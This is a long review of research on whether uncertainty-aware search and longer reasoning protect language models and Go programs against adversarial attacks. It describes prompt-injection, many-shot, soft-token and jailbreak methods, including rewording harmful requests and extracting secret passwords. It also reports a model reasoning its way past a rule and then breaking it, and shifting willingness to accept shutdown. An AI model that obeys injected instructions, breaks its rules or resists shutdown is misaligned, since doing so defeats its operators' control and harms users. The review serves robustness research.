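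| Best-of-N | 64.1% | 10.6% |
| Beam search | 64.6% | 10.6% |
| DORA | 68.8% | 13.6% |
| Uncertainty-aware, fixed rule | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| Uncertainty-aware, learned controller | 72.4% | 17.4% |

The paper's text gives 73.73% for the controller on MATH-500, but its 15 individual results average 72.4%. The advantage is fairly consistent across models, and the budgets include the extra scoring. Generating one reasoning step took about as long as 18 scoring passes. On AIME24, DORA and the fixed rule differ by less than one problem on average.

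Song and colleagues also tested the fixed rule and the controller without uncertainty estimates on three of the combinations. On MATH-500, the fixed rule scored 2.1 to 6.8 points lower and the controller 3.3 to 5.6 points lower. But these versions used the PRM's raw scores, so part of the drop may come from no longer averaging several passes. Testing a version that averages seven passes for every candidate but ignores the variance would show how much of the gain comes from the uncertainty estimates.

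### Whether the damage really grows more slowly

Song and colleagues argue that uncertainty-aware search changes how fast mistakes accumulate. Suppose that each step has a probability ε of including an unfamiliar candidate, that an ordinary search then chooses wrongly with probability at least ρ, and that each mistake lowers the chance of success by at least Δ. After T steps, expected accuracy has fallen by at least

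T · ε · ρ · Δ

which grows linearly with the number of steps. For a search that averages K(t) scores at step t and adds their bonus, they derive an upper limit on the loss of

2ε · Σ √(2 ln t / K(t)) + a constant

If K(t) grows at least in proportion to t, this limit grows about as fast as √(T ln T), which is slower than linear.

The proof assumes that the PRM's scores are unbiased, meaning that their average over all plausible versions of the PRM equals the true value. An exploit relies on this being false. If b is the bias of a score, the same proof limits the loss from a choice to

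2√(2 ln t / K(t)) + b(chosen step) − b(best step)

More scoring shrinks the first part but not the difference between the biases. If an attacker can keep finding steps that the PRM overrates by 0.2 relative to the best alternative, the limit again grows linearly with T.

The proof also gives every candidate the same bonus, so the candidate with the highest total is the one with the highest average, and the proof works without the bonus. The slower growth comes from averaging more and more unbiased scores, while the result for ordinary search assumes that errors persist. The comparison therefore doesn't show that optimism helps.

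The limit is also of little use for searches of realistic length. With ε = 0.1 and t scores at step t, it allows a loss of about 2.6 plus the constant after 20 steps, although accuracy cannot fall by more than 1. If the number of scores per step stays fixed, as it roughly does in the fixed-rule version, the limit grows slightly faster than linearly. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is, but they measure ordinary problem-solving rather than resistance to attack.

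### A negative result with the same idea

*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested a separate method with the same name. The method trains a second model to predict when the PRM's scores are unreliable, and the search generates more continuations where that model predicts high uncertainty.

The uncertainty model did well on held-out data similar to its training data. But the search only matched ordinary beam search when used with instruction-tuned language models, which are trained to follow requests. It did worse than beam search with reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the gap grew as the search used more computation.

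*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* attributes this to search producing text unlike the training data of either the PRM or the uncertainty model. The PRM scores some of this text too highly, and the uncertainty model fails to flag those scores. Held-out data doesn't test for this problem, because no search has selected that data for high scores.

The paper does not directly contradict Song and colleagues, who estimated uncertainty with dropout instead of a separate model and tested only instruction-tuned language models. Together, the results suggest that the benefit depends heavily on how the search estimates uncertainty and which language model it guides.

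### Process reward models that report their reliability

A PRM can also learn to output its uncertainty along with its score. Developers often create training data by having a language model finish each partial solution several times, then train the PRM to predict the share of attempts that succeed. That share is only an estimate of the true chance of success, which could be above or below 75% when 12 of 16 attempts succeed.

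Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, introduce BetaPRM, which predicts a range of plausible success probabilities. It outputs an average μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the range is narrower. The uncertainty is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

With μ = 0.8, a concentration of 3 gives an uncertainty of 0.20, and a concentration of 63 gives 0.05. Training rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the observed number of successes. A narrow range in the wrong place gives that number a low probability, so the model should learn to widen the range where its predictions tend to miss.

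Li and colleagues use this estimate to lower a solution's score according to the share of its steps that are highly uncertain. On four sets of problems with images, mostly mathematics, this raised best-of-16 accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average over a standard PRM, depending on the underlying model.

The search also uses the PRM's uncertainty to decide when to stop. It generates a few solutions and stops if a pessimistic score for the best one is higher than an optimistic score for every other. Otherwise it cuts off a competing solution at the first step that looks poor, or at the most uncertain step, and generates new endings from there. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than generating 16 complete solutions, and accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.0 points. Without early stopping, accuracy was usually slightly lower than with ordinary best-of-16. Stopping early may help partly because it gives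 the PRM fewer chances to choose an overrated answer.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of error. A stronger language model often generates the PRM's training data, so the PRM learns how often that model would succeed. A weaker model may succeed less often from the same point, in which case the scores are too high for it even if the PRM has learned its training data perfectly.

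BayesianPRM has several scoring heads, small output networks that share one large network. Another small network weights the heads by their estimated reliability on each partial solution. The method then multiplies each weight by exp(−score/β), so that lower scores count for more, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. For example, if two equally reliable heads give 0.9 and 0.5 and β is 0.2, the weighted average is about 0.55, while the ordinary average is 0.70.

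BayesianPRM averaged 56.5% with best-of-16 on four sets of image problems, compared with 55.7% for BetaPRM and 55.0% for a standard PRM. These differences are small given that results on individual sets often varied by about a point between training runs. BetaPRM chose slightly better answers than the standard PRM even though its scores were further from the measured success rates on all four of the paper's error measures.

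### Errors that come with low uncertainty

These methods can correct an error only if something marks the score as uncertain. If both of BayesianPRM's heads in the example give 0.9, the result is 0.9 for any value of β, even if the solution is wrong. Subtracting uncertainty from a score has little effect when the uncertainty is close to zero, and a search that examines uncertain options more closely will not do so for this one.

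Sharing a network makes such agreement more likely. The scoring heads in BayesianPRM all read the same internal representation, as do the ten random components in Yu and colleagues' value model. If the network represents a subtle mistake almost the same way as a correct step, every head will probably give the mistake the same high score. Dropout varies the representation somewhat, but all the passes use the same trained weights.

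Many versions of KataGo's network misjudged the same rings, and Pelrine also beat separately trained programs with the cyclic attack, so separate training doesn't always prevent shared errors. It can still help. The original adversary rarely beat Leela Zero or the vision transformer, so comparing KataGo's scores with theirs might reveal many of the positions KataGo misjudges. An attacker would then need rings that both KataGo and the program it is compared with misjudge. Pelrine's wins and the fine-tuned adversary's success against the transformer suggest that such rings exist, but finding them could take more training.

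The channels in KataGo's network that responded differently to complete and broken rings may also provide a warning. A method that recognised their response as unusual might flag a ring even though the value network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning. No one appears to have tried this, and the same channels might respond unusually in many harmless positions.

An attacker could also target the uncertainty estimate. If the program is pessimistic, the attacker could try to make good moves seem uncertain so that the program avoids them. If the program evaluates uncertain options more closely, the attacker could create harmless complications that use up the budget. BetaPRM's early stopping would be open to a simpler attack, because one overrated answer with low uncertainty could end the search before it generated anything better.

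None of these papers tests its method against an adversary trained to exploit it. The language-model studies use ordinary problems, Oren and colleagues use programming and grid puzzles, and Vadocz's agents play one another. KataGo comes closest to such a test. Its uncertainty weighting predates the cyclic attack and was probably active in at least some of the games it lost, but no one seems to have compared the attack's success with the weighting on and off. That comparison would need a new adversary trained for each setting, since adversaries often do worse against programs they did not train on.

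## Longer reasoning as a defence for language models

Language models that write out longer reasoning have faced opponents trying to break them, unlike the uncertainty-aware searches. In January 2025, *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, measured how the success rate of attacks on two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, changed as the models reasoned for longer. In many of the tests, the rate fell towards zero.

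A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers could request more or less of it. They also varied the attacker's resources, such as the length of an attack or the number of attempts. They did not train the models to resist these attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect, and they added defensive prompts only in the image tests. The paper presents most results as coloured plots, so the overall pattern is clearer than the exact rates.

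### Sums with an injected message

In the simplest tests, the models had to add two numbers, multiply them or solve a problem from MATH. Each prompt began with an instruction to ignore everything between two tags. The attacker could write anything between the tags, and the real question came after them. The attacker tried to make the model answer with 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer.

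Zaremba and colleagues used three main attacks:

- A many-shot attack fills the space between the tags with worked examples that all end in the kind of wrong answer the attacker wants. A longer attack contains more examples.
- An attacking program, built around a smaller reasoning model, writes a message, receives a description of how the victim responded and tries again, up to 25 times. One of its messages announced a system error that required every answer to be 42.
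- A soft-token attack needs access to the model's internals. It inserts lists of numbers in place of words, and the attacker tunes the numbers until the model gives the wrong answer.

Longer many-shot attacks worked more often, but at any fixed length the success rate tended to zero as the model reasoned more, sometimes after rising at first. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), explains that a model has to solve the problem before it can give the altered answer the attacker wants, so a model that hardly reasons may fail to give it.

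The attacking program's results look similar but are harder to interpret. The paper plots them against the computation the model used during a whole series of attempts. A series ends at the first success, so if the computation is added up across the series, successful attacks would tend to appear at low computation even if reasoning gave no protection. The many-shot results don't have this problem, because each attack is a single prompt.

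Soft tokens were the most powerful attack. With no limit on the size of the numbers in them, adding more soft tokens quickly brought the attack's success rate close to 100%. With a limit, more reasoning helped, but a large enough number of soft tokens still worked well at every reasoning length tested. The models did worst when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

### Web pages and altered images

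Attackers can often reach a deployed model by hiding instructions in the web pages and documents it reads, which is called prompt injection. Zaremba and colleagues gave the models difficult factual questions, each with a web page that contained the answer. They added instructions to the page telling the model to output the word "COMPROMISED". More reasoning cut the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

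In a second test, the models received a series of web results with an injection in the last one. The attack's success rate approached zero once the models reasoned for long enough. Repeating the injection up to 256 times made little difference, possibly because other messages came between the last web page and the final answer.

Reasoning helped much less with images. The researchers used Attack-Bard, a set of photographs that an earlier team had altered slightly to mislead Google's Bard chatbot. They counted an attack as successful if a version of o1 that reads images named the wrong object. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the success rate fell from 46% to 39% and showed no sign of approaching zero.

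The same model named the object correctly in about 90% of the unaltered photographs, and its accuracy on those also rose by a few percentage points with more reasoning. Some of the improvement on the altered images may therefore reflect better object recognition in general rather than resistance to attack.

### Requests a model should refuse

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. Zaremba and colleagues combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 requests that break OpenAI's policies. For each request, they averaged the scores of the worst 10% of responses, which approximates an attacker who already knows the best jailbreaks for that request. The models' scores improved almost steadily as they reasoned more.

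The attacking program did much better because it could reword the request. At every reasoning length, it succeeded within a few attempts, often by removing whatever made the request harmful. In one case, it turned a question about hiding suicide plans from crisis helplines into a general question about online privacy. The automatic grader compared the model's answer with the original request, so it could count the answer as a violation even if OpenAI's policies allowed the model to answer the reworded question.

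Many-shot attacks had a similar problem. They succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests but up to 25% when the researchers put them in the past tense, and more reasoning did not seem to help. The grader penalised one answer about how people used to plagiarise academic work, although the researchers found nothing illegal in it.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute these results to ambiguity in the policies and the grading rather than to a lack of robustness. That is plausible, but it also means that the tests provide little evidence about robustness. If the grader often counts acceptable answers as violations, a flat success rate could hide either a real improvement or a real failure. Better grading might not solve this problem, since even human judges often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules.

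The researchers also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five reasoning levels. The testers didn't know which level they were attacking. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried those prompts on the other four levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
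| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, but the number barely differed among the three levels in between. The success rates in the second row probably exaggerate the benefit of reasoning, because the lowest level was tested on prompts that had already worked against more reasoning, while the highest was tested only on prompts that had worked against less.

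### Four conditions for a safe response

Reasoning helped most when the rule left little room for interpretation. An instruction to ignore the text between two tags is clear, and anyone can check whether the model answered 42. A policy against helping with wrongdoing is less clear, because whether information is harmful can depend on the context.

Zaremba and colleagues list four things a model needs in order to respond safely under attack:

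1. It can separate the parts of its input, so that it can tell data from instructions and knows which instructions have priority.
2. A specification exists that defines what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows the specification, either because it is in the prompt or because the model learned it in training.
4. The model can apply the specification to particular cases, including cases unlike those in its training.

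They conclude that more reasoning helps with the fourth condition but does not fully solve it, and that their work does not address the other three. They compare the model to a judge. More time to think can help a judge apply a clear law to an unusual case, but it doesn't close the loopholes in a badly written one.

The design of the arithmetic tests almost guaranteed the first three conditions, because tags marked the text to ignore and the rule was in the prompt. A deployed assistant often has to work out which text is an instruction and whether the user wrote it. The results also depend on the model using its extra reasoning on the task, which an attacker can sometimes prevent.

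### A replication with open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 smaller reasoning models that anyone can download. They controlled the length of the reasoning with budget forcing, which sets a target, here between 100 and 16,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). If the model reaches the target, the software ends its reasoning and adds "Final Answer:" to make it answer immediately. If the model is about to stop sooner, the software adds "Wait," and the model continues.

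In the prompt-injection test, the models had to carry out a task on text that also contained an unrelated question, such as what books are made of. The prompt told them to ignore any instructions in the text. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored the question about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000.

Another test measured whether users could trick a model into revealing a secret password from its instructions. QwQ-32B kept the password secret in about 60% of cases with 100 reasoning tokens and 80% with 16,000. Most other models also improved. But on 450 harmful requests, more reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length.

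Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for longer reasoning to help. Another possible explanation is that the prompts in the first two tests included detailed rules, while the harmful requests in the third came with none, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. Repeating the third test with a written policy in the prompt would help distinguish the two explanations.

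These figures may also overstate the benefit of longer reasoning. A reasoning model cut off after 100 tokens may not have finished restating the question. Some of the gain between 100 and 16,000 tokens may therefore come from letting the model reason normally, rather than from making it reason for longer than usual.

The attacks were also fairly simple and did not adapt to the models, yet about a quarter of the injections still worked on QwQ-32B at the longest setting. These figures are based only on the final answer, so they apply only if the attacker can't read the reasoning.

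### Why reasoning helps less when a model misreads its input

To explain the weak results on images, McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation protects a model more when the components of the attacked input resemble its training data. A model trained on altered images may recognise enough of a new one to apply a rule to it, while a model without that training may be unable to follow the rule.

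The researchers tested three related models that read images. One had no training against altered images, one had a little and one had a lot. The prompt asked about an object's shape, colour or texture. The attacker, who had full access to the model, adjusted the image step by step to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. As a defence, the researchers added text that described the object correctly and told the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the image. They then repeated the description to make the model process more text.

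The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed across 12 combinations of image and question, when large changes to the image were allowed.

| Earlier training on altered images | No defensive text | Description given once | Description given five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 steps | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| A little | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| A lot | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The defensive text helped the best-trained model far more than the others. But this is weak evidence about longer reasoning, because the models didn't reason and the text gave them the correct answer. Most of the gain came from including the text once, and the further increase from 50.8 to 63.2 steps could be due to chance.

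McDonald and colleagues also returned to Attack-Bard and compared the models' accuracy with and without written reasoning.

| Earlier training on altered images | Unaltered images, without and with reasoning | Altered images, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% and 82.0% | 38.0% and 44.5% |
| A little | 61.5% and 71.0% | 56.0% and 65.5% |
| A lot | 62.0% and 72.5% | 62.0% and 73.0% |

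Reasoning helped the untrained model about half as much on altered images as on unaltered ones, while the other two models gained about equally on both. This fits the hypothesis, but with only 200 images, the difference between gains of 6.5 and 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Two much larger models without this training gained 0.5 and 5 points on altered images, so size alone did not make reasoning effective.

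Their most direct test applied budget forcing to InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model. Thousands of tokens of reasoning produced a significant gain only after the researchers retrained the part of the model that processes images. In one example, the altered photograph showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning, while the original model mentioned it four times, wrote that it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

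KataGo has not shown the same pattern. Against the more durable attacks on it, each doubling of search helped networks trained on rings about as much as those that weren't. However, each KataGo network faced a different adversary, usually one trained to beat it, while all the models in the Attack-Bard tests were tested on the same altered images.

### Claude with and without extended thinking

Anthropic's Claude models can work with or without extended thinking, a mode in which they write out more reasoning before they respond or act. Anthropic has compared the two modes in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The table shows the share of prompt injection attempts that succeeded with no additional safeguards in place. Each cell gives the figure with thinking first, then the figure without.

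| Model | Coding | Using a computer | Using a web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% / 31.6% | 41.8% / 19.0% | 20.5% / 16.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.3% / 0.7% | 28.0% / 35.4% | 6.4% / 5.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0% / 0% | 17.8% / 20.0% | 0.29% / 0.49% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.0% / 17.4% | 7.1% / 6.2% | 31.5% / 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.29% | 2.3% / 6.0% | 0.93% / 1.01% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.41% | 0.54% / 0.39% | 3.7% / 4.3% |

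The first three rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), and the last three from its *System Card* for Opus 5 (July 2026). The tests changed between the two cards, so only the two figures within a cell are directly comparable.

Thinking lowered the attackers' success rate in nine of the 18 comparisons, raised it in eight and made no difference in one. Many of the differences are tiny, but two of the largest are both for Opus 4.8, where thinking helped in coding and hurt in the browser. In coding, attackers succeeded at least once in 23 of 40 scenarios with thinking and 38 without. In the browser, they succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios with thinking and 60 without. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

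An external benchmark also found no consistent benefit. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, gave attackers 100 attempts per scenario against Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The attackers succeeded 21.7% of the time when the model used thinking and 14.8% when it did not. The benchmark has only 19 scenarios, so the difference amounts to little more than one scenario. Anthropic could not examine the test cases, and its other tests of Opus 4.6 did not show attacks succeeding more often with thinking.

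These results don't directly contradict Zaremba and colleagues. Anthropic compared two modes rather than a range of reasoning lengths, and if the attacks were developed mainly against one mode, the comparison could favour the other. The tasks were also more realistic. An instruction to output "COMPROMISED" has nothing to do with a factual question, while an injection on a web page can look like part of the task. A model that reasons for longer may then put more effort into carrying out the instruction than into checking where it came from. That explanation is speculative, and it doesn't account for the large benefit in coding.

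In the browser tests, additional safeguards mattered far more than thinking. Anthropic has a mode that scans incoming material for injections and blocks potentially dangerous actions. With that mode on, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 fell to 0.08%, with or without thinking.

All of these results are for one company's models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, reports tests of prompt injection only through connectors, which link the model to other services, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*.

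### Rereading a rule and running the same network again

One reasoning chain that Zaremba and colleagues published suggests how longer reasoning can defeat an attack. The attacker had filled the tagged section with 22 examples that all ended in 42. In its reasoning, the model identified this pattern, returned to the instruction to ignore that section, and calculated 66 × 53 as 3,000 + 180 + 300 + 18 = 3,498.

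The attacker controlled part of the prompt, but not the rule or the question. Rereading the rule and doing the multiplication therefore gave the model evidence partly independent of its first impression. KataGo usually has no such evidence in a cyclic attack, because its search repeatedly uses the same network to evaluate the same ring.

This contrast is an inference from the two sets of experiments, which no one has compared directly. An invented example shows why independence would matter. Suppose that a model's first impression follows the attacker's message 60% of the time, and that one check catches half of those mistakes. Four checks reduce the failure rate to less than 4% if each one independently catches half of the remaining mistakes, but the rate stays at 30% after any number of checks if they all miss the same ones.

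The same reasoning fits several of the other results. A small search probably stopped the pass attack on KataGo because it could reach an exact result. A language model given an ambiguous request has no exact result to reach, so it has to rely on its own judgement again. A model that looks again at an altered image may repeat its first mistake, as apparently happened with the weevil's snout.

Rereading a rule is only a partly independent check, because the same model does it with the attacker's text still in its context. The model may also fail to act on a correct check. In one successful soft-token attack, the model solved the problem correctly, wrote that it should ignore the tagged text, repeated that the answer was 259, and then answered 42.

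A model's reasoning can also lead it to break a rule when no attacker is involved. Anthropic found a case in which a near-final version of Opus 5 had clear instructions not to use a command-line tool to fetch web pages. Its reasoning mentioned the rule and included an argument that the rule did not apply, and the model then used the tool.

Longer reasoning might also help for a simpler reason: it puts more text between the attack and the answer, which could weaken the attack's influence even if the model doesn't use that text to check anything. Researchers could test this by replacing the reasoning with unrelated text of the same length. If the attacks still failed as often, distance would explain the protection. If they succeeded more often, the content of the reasoning must matter. Researchers could then remove only the passages where the model rereads the rule or recomputes the answer,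 to measure how much of the protection comes from those checks.

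## Where longer reasoning fails or does harm

Most of the evidence that longer reasoning protects language models is based only on the final answer. But the reasoning itself can do damage, for example if it contains a password that an attacker can read. A model may also spend its extra reasoning on the wrong thing, or reason its way from a correct answer to a wrong one when nobody is attacking it.

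### Reasoning that an attacker can read

Some companies hide their models' reasoning from users, but anyone who runs an open model can read all of it. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on the same kinds of open models, judging the reasoning instead of the final answer. Robustness now fell as reasoning got longer, reversing the earlier trend. On prompt injection, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. It fell by about 60 percentage points in the password test, and the models' robustness on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points.

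A simple calculation shows why length matters. Suppose that each token has a small chance p of revealing something harmful, independently of the others. The chance that L tokens are all harmless is (1 − p)^L, so the chance of at least one harmful token is

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 0.0001, this is about 1% after 100 tokens, 10% after 1,000 and 80% after 16,000.

Real tokens are not independent. A model that starts to recite a password will probably finish it, and one that has firmly refused a request may go on to write thousands of safe tokens. Prompts also differ, and if half of them carry no risk, the overall failure rate can never exceed 50%. Wu and colleagues' version of the argument doesn't strictly need independence, because the formula gives a minimum failure rate as long as the risk at every step is at least p, whatever the model has written so far. But that is also a strong assumption,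 since the risk may drop almost to zero after a refusal.

The direction of the result was nearly guaranteed for passwords. The software cuts off or extends the reasoning, so a long chain starts like a short one, and a password that appears in the first 100 tokens is still there after 16,000. The new information is the size of the effect, which is large.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Leaked passwords and dangerous instructions do harm whether they appear in the reasoning or the final answer. Prompt injection usually aims to change the final answer, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, a model has not really failed if it considers the injected task in its reasoning but leaves it out of the answer.

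Attackers can also exploit the reasoning itself. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) found in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* that some AI agents can mistake outside text for their own reasoning, although susceptibility varied greatly between models.

### Too little reasoning, or reasoning about the wrong thing

An attacker may be able to stop a model from using its extra reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found an input that made o1-mini reason much less than usual and made attacks on it more successful. The input was much less effective on o1-preview. Their other attacks did not usually work by shortening the reasoning. In most cases the amount of reasoning barely changed, and in some it increased.

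Attacks can also succeed more often when a model reasons for an unusually long time. Zaremba and colleagues found this at every reasoning level they requested except the lowest, when they compared the 5% of cases in which the model reasoned most with typical cases. This is compatible with their main finding that raising the level helps on average, because a model that reasons far more than usual at a given level may be stuck in a loop.

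The comparison doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the failures. A confusing attack could both make the model reason for longer and be more likely to succeed. But the researchers' attacking program sometimes found messages that made the model reason at length about a distraction.

A monitor could flag unusual amounts of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues suggest flagging reasoning that is too short. Flagging long reasoning would probably cause more false alarms, because hard problems also require long reasoning.

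Attackers can also wear a model down over several turns of conversation. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models against such attacks. Most held up better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. Half of the failures came from self-doubt or giving in to social pressure. A defence that works for ordinary models, based on the model's confidence in its answers, failed because long reasoning had made the models overconfident. The defence worked better when random values replaced the models' actual confidence.

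More reasoning can still help. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in an environment that steers them towards worse choices. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort.

### Losing track of the original input

If reasoning protects a model partly by putting more text between the attack and the answer, that text could also weaken the influence of the model's instructions and safety training. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the internal signals behind a model's refusals weaken as unrelated reasoning grows longer.

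Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, looked for a similar effect in mathematics. They added nonsense to the 30 AIME24 problems and varied how long two Qwen3 models could reason.

| Model | Reasoning limit | Accuracy on original problems | Accuracy with added nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None allowed | 20.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2,048 tokens | 24.6% | 20.4% |
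| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 tokens | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | None allowed | 31.7% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,048 tokens | 40.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4,096 tokens | 49.2% | 43.3% |

The nonsense reduced the smaller model's correct answers by 10% without reasoning and by 21% at the longest reasoning setting. Wu, Xiong and colleagues call this pattern "alignment collapse", which is misleading because both models solved more of the altered problems when they reasoned for longer. The gaps are also small, since 6.7 percentage points on 30 problems is two problems.

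The same paper has one clearer example of harm. On a set of logic problems with added nonsense, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 79.6% at 2,048 tokens to 73.3% at 4,096, still well above its 55.2% without reasoning. In all the paper's other accuracy tests, including one with Claude Haiku 4.5, longer reasoning raised accuracy on the altered problems.

The researchers blame the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier piece of text affects the next one. They argue that as the reasoning grows, it draws attention away from the original input. Their proposed method repeatedly strengthens the input's influence and needs no retraining. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that more reasoning effort made responses safer, particularly when the input was long, so this dilution is not inevitable.

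### Worse answers without an attacker

A search guided by a learned scorer can lose accuracy as it grows, and so can a single chain of reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models on tasks designed to reveal such losses. They needed special tasks because the models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. The results are therefore better evidence of how longer reasoning can fail than of how often it does.

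The experiments varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled tests, the prompt specified how much the model should reason. In the natural tests, each model chose its own reasoning length and answered every question five times, and its shorter attempts were compared with its longer ones.

In the simplest questions, the model had to count two things, so the answer was always two. In one example, the model must say how many fruits there are, given an apple, an orange and a friend's riddle about a 61% probability that they are particular varieties. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85 to 90% with long reasoning. With five distractions in the prompt and no set reasoning length, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from about 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was much more stable, and when the distraction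 was code and the reasoning length was controlled, its accuracy rose with more reasoning.

Some mistakes came from confusing a simple question with a well-known problem. One question gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models often treated this as the birthday paradox and began a complicated solution. In the controlled tests, adding more distractions made o3 more accurate, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

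In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students and their grades largely fixed this.

The natural and controlled tests need separate interpretations. On logic puzzles, longer attempts were less accurate for all nine models in the natural tests, but results were mixed in the controlled tests. A likely reason is that a model that makes an early mistake runs into contradictions and keeps writing to resolve them, so the mistake causes the extra length rather than the reverse. The controlled tests avoid this problem, although asking for a lot of reasoning may suggest to the model that a simple question is harder than it looks.

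More reasoning can also change how a model answers multiple-choice questions about being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answer that accepted shutdown 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76% with more reasoning. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

### Making a model keep going

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, lengthened reasoning by adding "Wait", as Wu and colleagues did. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 scored 82.2% on GSM8K with an average of 385 reasoning tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000.

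They explain the rise and fall with a model in which extra reasoning only makes the answers more scattered. Suppose the answers follow a normal distribution with variance s², and the reward is a bell curve with variance r² around the right answer. If the centres of the two curves are a distance g apart, the expected reward is

exp(−g² / (2(r² + s²))) / √(2π(r² + s²))

With g = 2 and r = 1, the expected reward is 0.054 when s² = 0, rises to 0.121 when s² = 3, and falls to 0.039 when s² = 99. A little scatter moves some answers closer to the right one, but too much spreads them thinly over wrong ones. If the model's answers are already centred on the right one, any scatter lowers the expected reward.

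Measurements by Ghosal and colleagues fit part of this account. After each extension of the reasoning, they sampled several answers and calculated their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains in accuracy are largely an illusion caused by this scatter. That seems too strong, because a model that is already right 82% of the time has little to gain from random changes to its answers when there are many wrong numbers and only one right one. A short extension more plausibly lets it correct some real mistakes. The later decline may also come partly from the method. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that reasoning eventually becomes unstable and repetitive as it lengthens. Ghosal and colleagues also tested only fairly small models, with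 up to 8 billion parameters.

A budget of 16,000 tokens worked better when the model wrote several separate chains and returned the most common answer than when it extended one chain. On GSM8K, voting raised the small model's accuracy by 10.1 points over its normal reasoning, while extending a single chain lowered it by 11.8. As with averaging in a tree search, voting doesn't remove a mistake that most of the chains share.

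Reasoning can also make a model more willing to guess. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 12.6% of the factual questions correctly without reasoning and 22.4% with it, but its hallucination rate rose from 29.1% to 48.1%. For GPT-5, reasoning raised accuracy and lowered the hallucination rate.

### Reasoning without written steps

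Latent reasoning models don't write their reasoning out. Before answering, they produce a short series of internal lists of numbers, typically about ten, which are supposed to do the work of written steps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested eight such models, five with text and three with images. In the strongest text test, an attacker with full access to the model placed five tokens before each problem, chosen to cause a wrong answer without changing the right one. These are the results on GSM8K:

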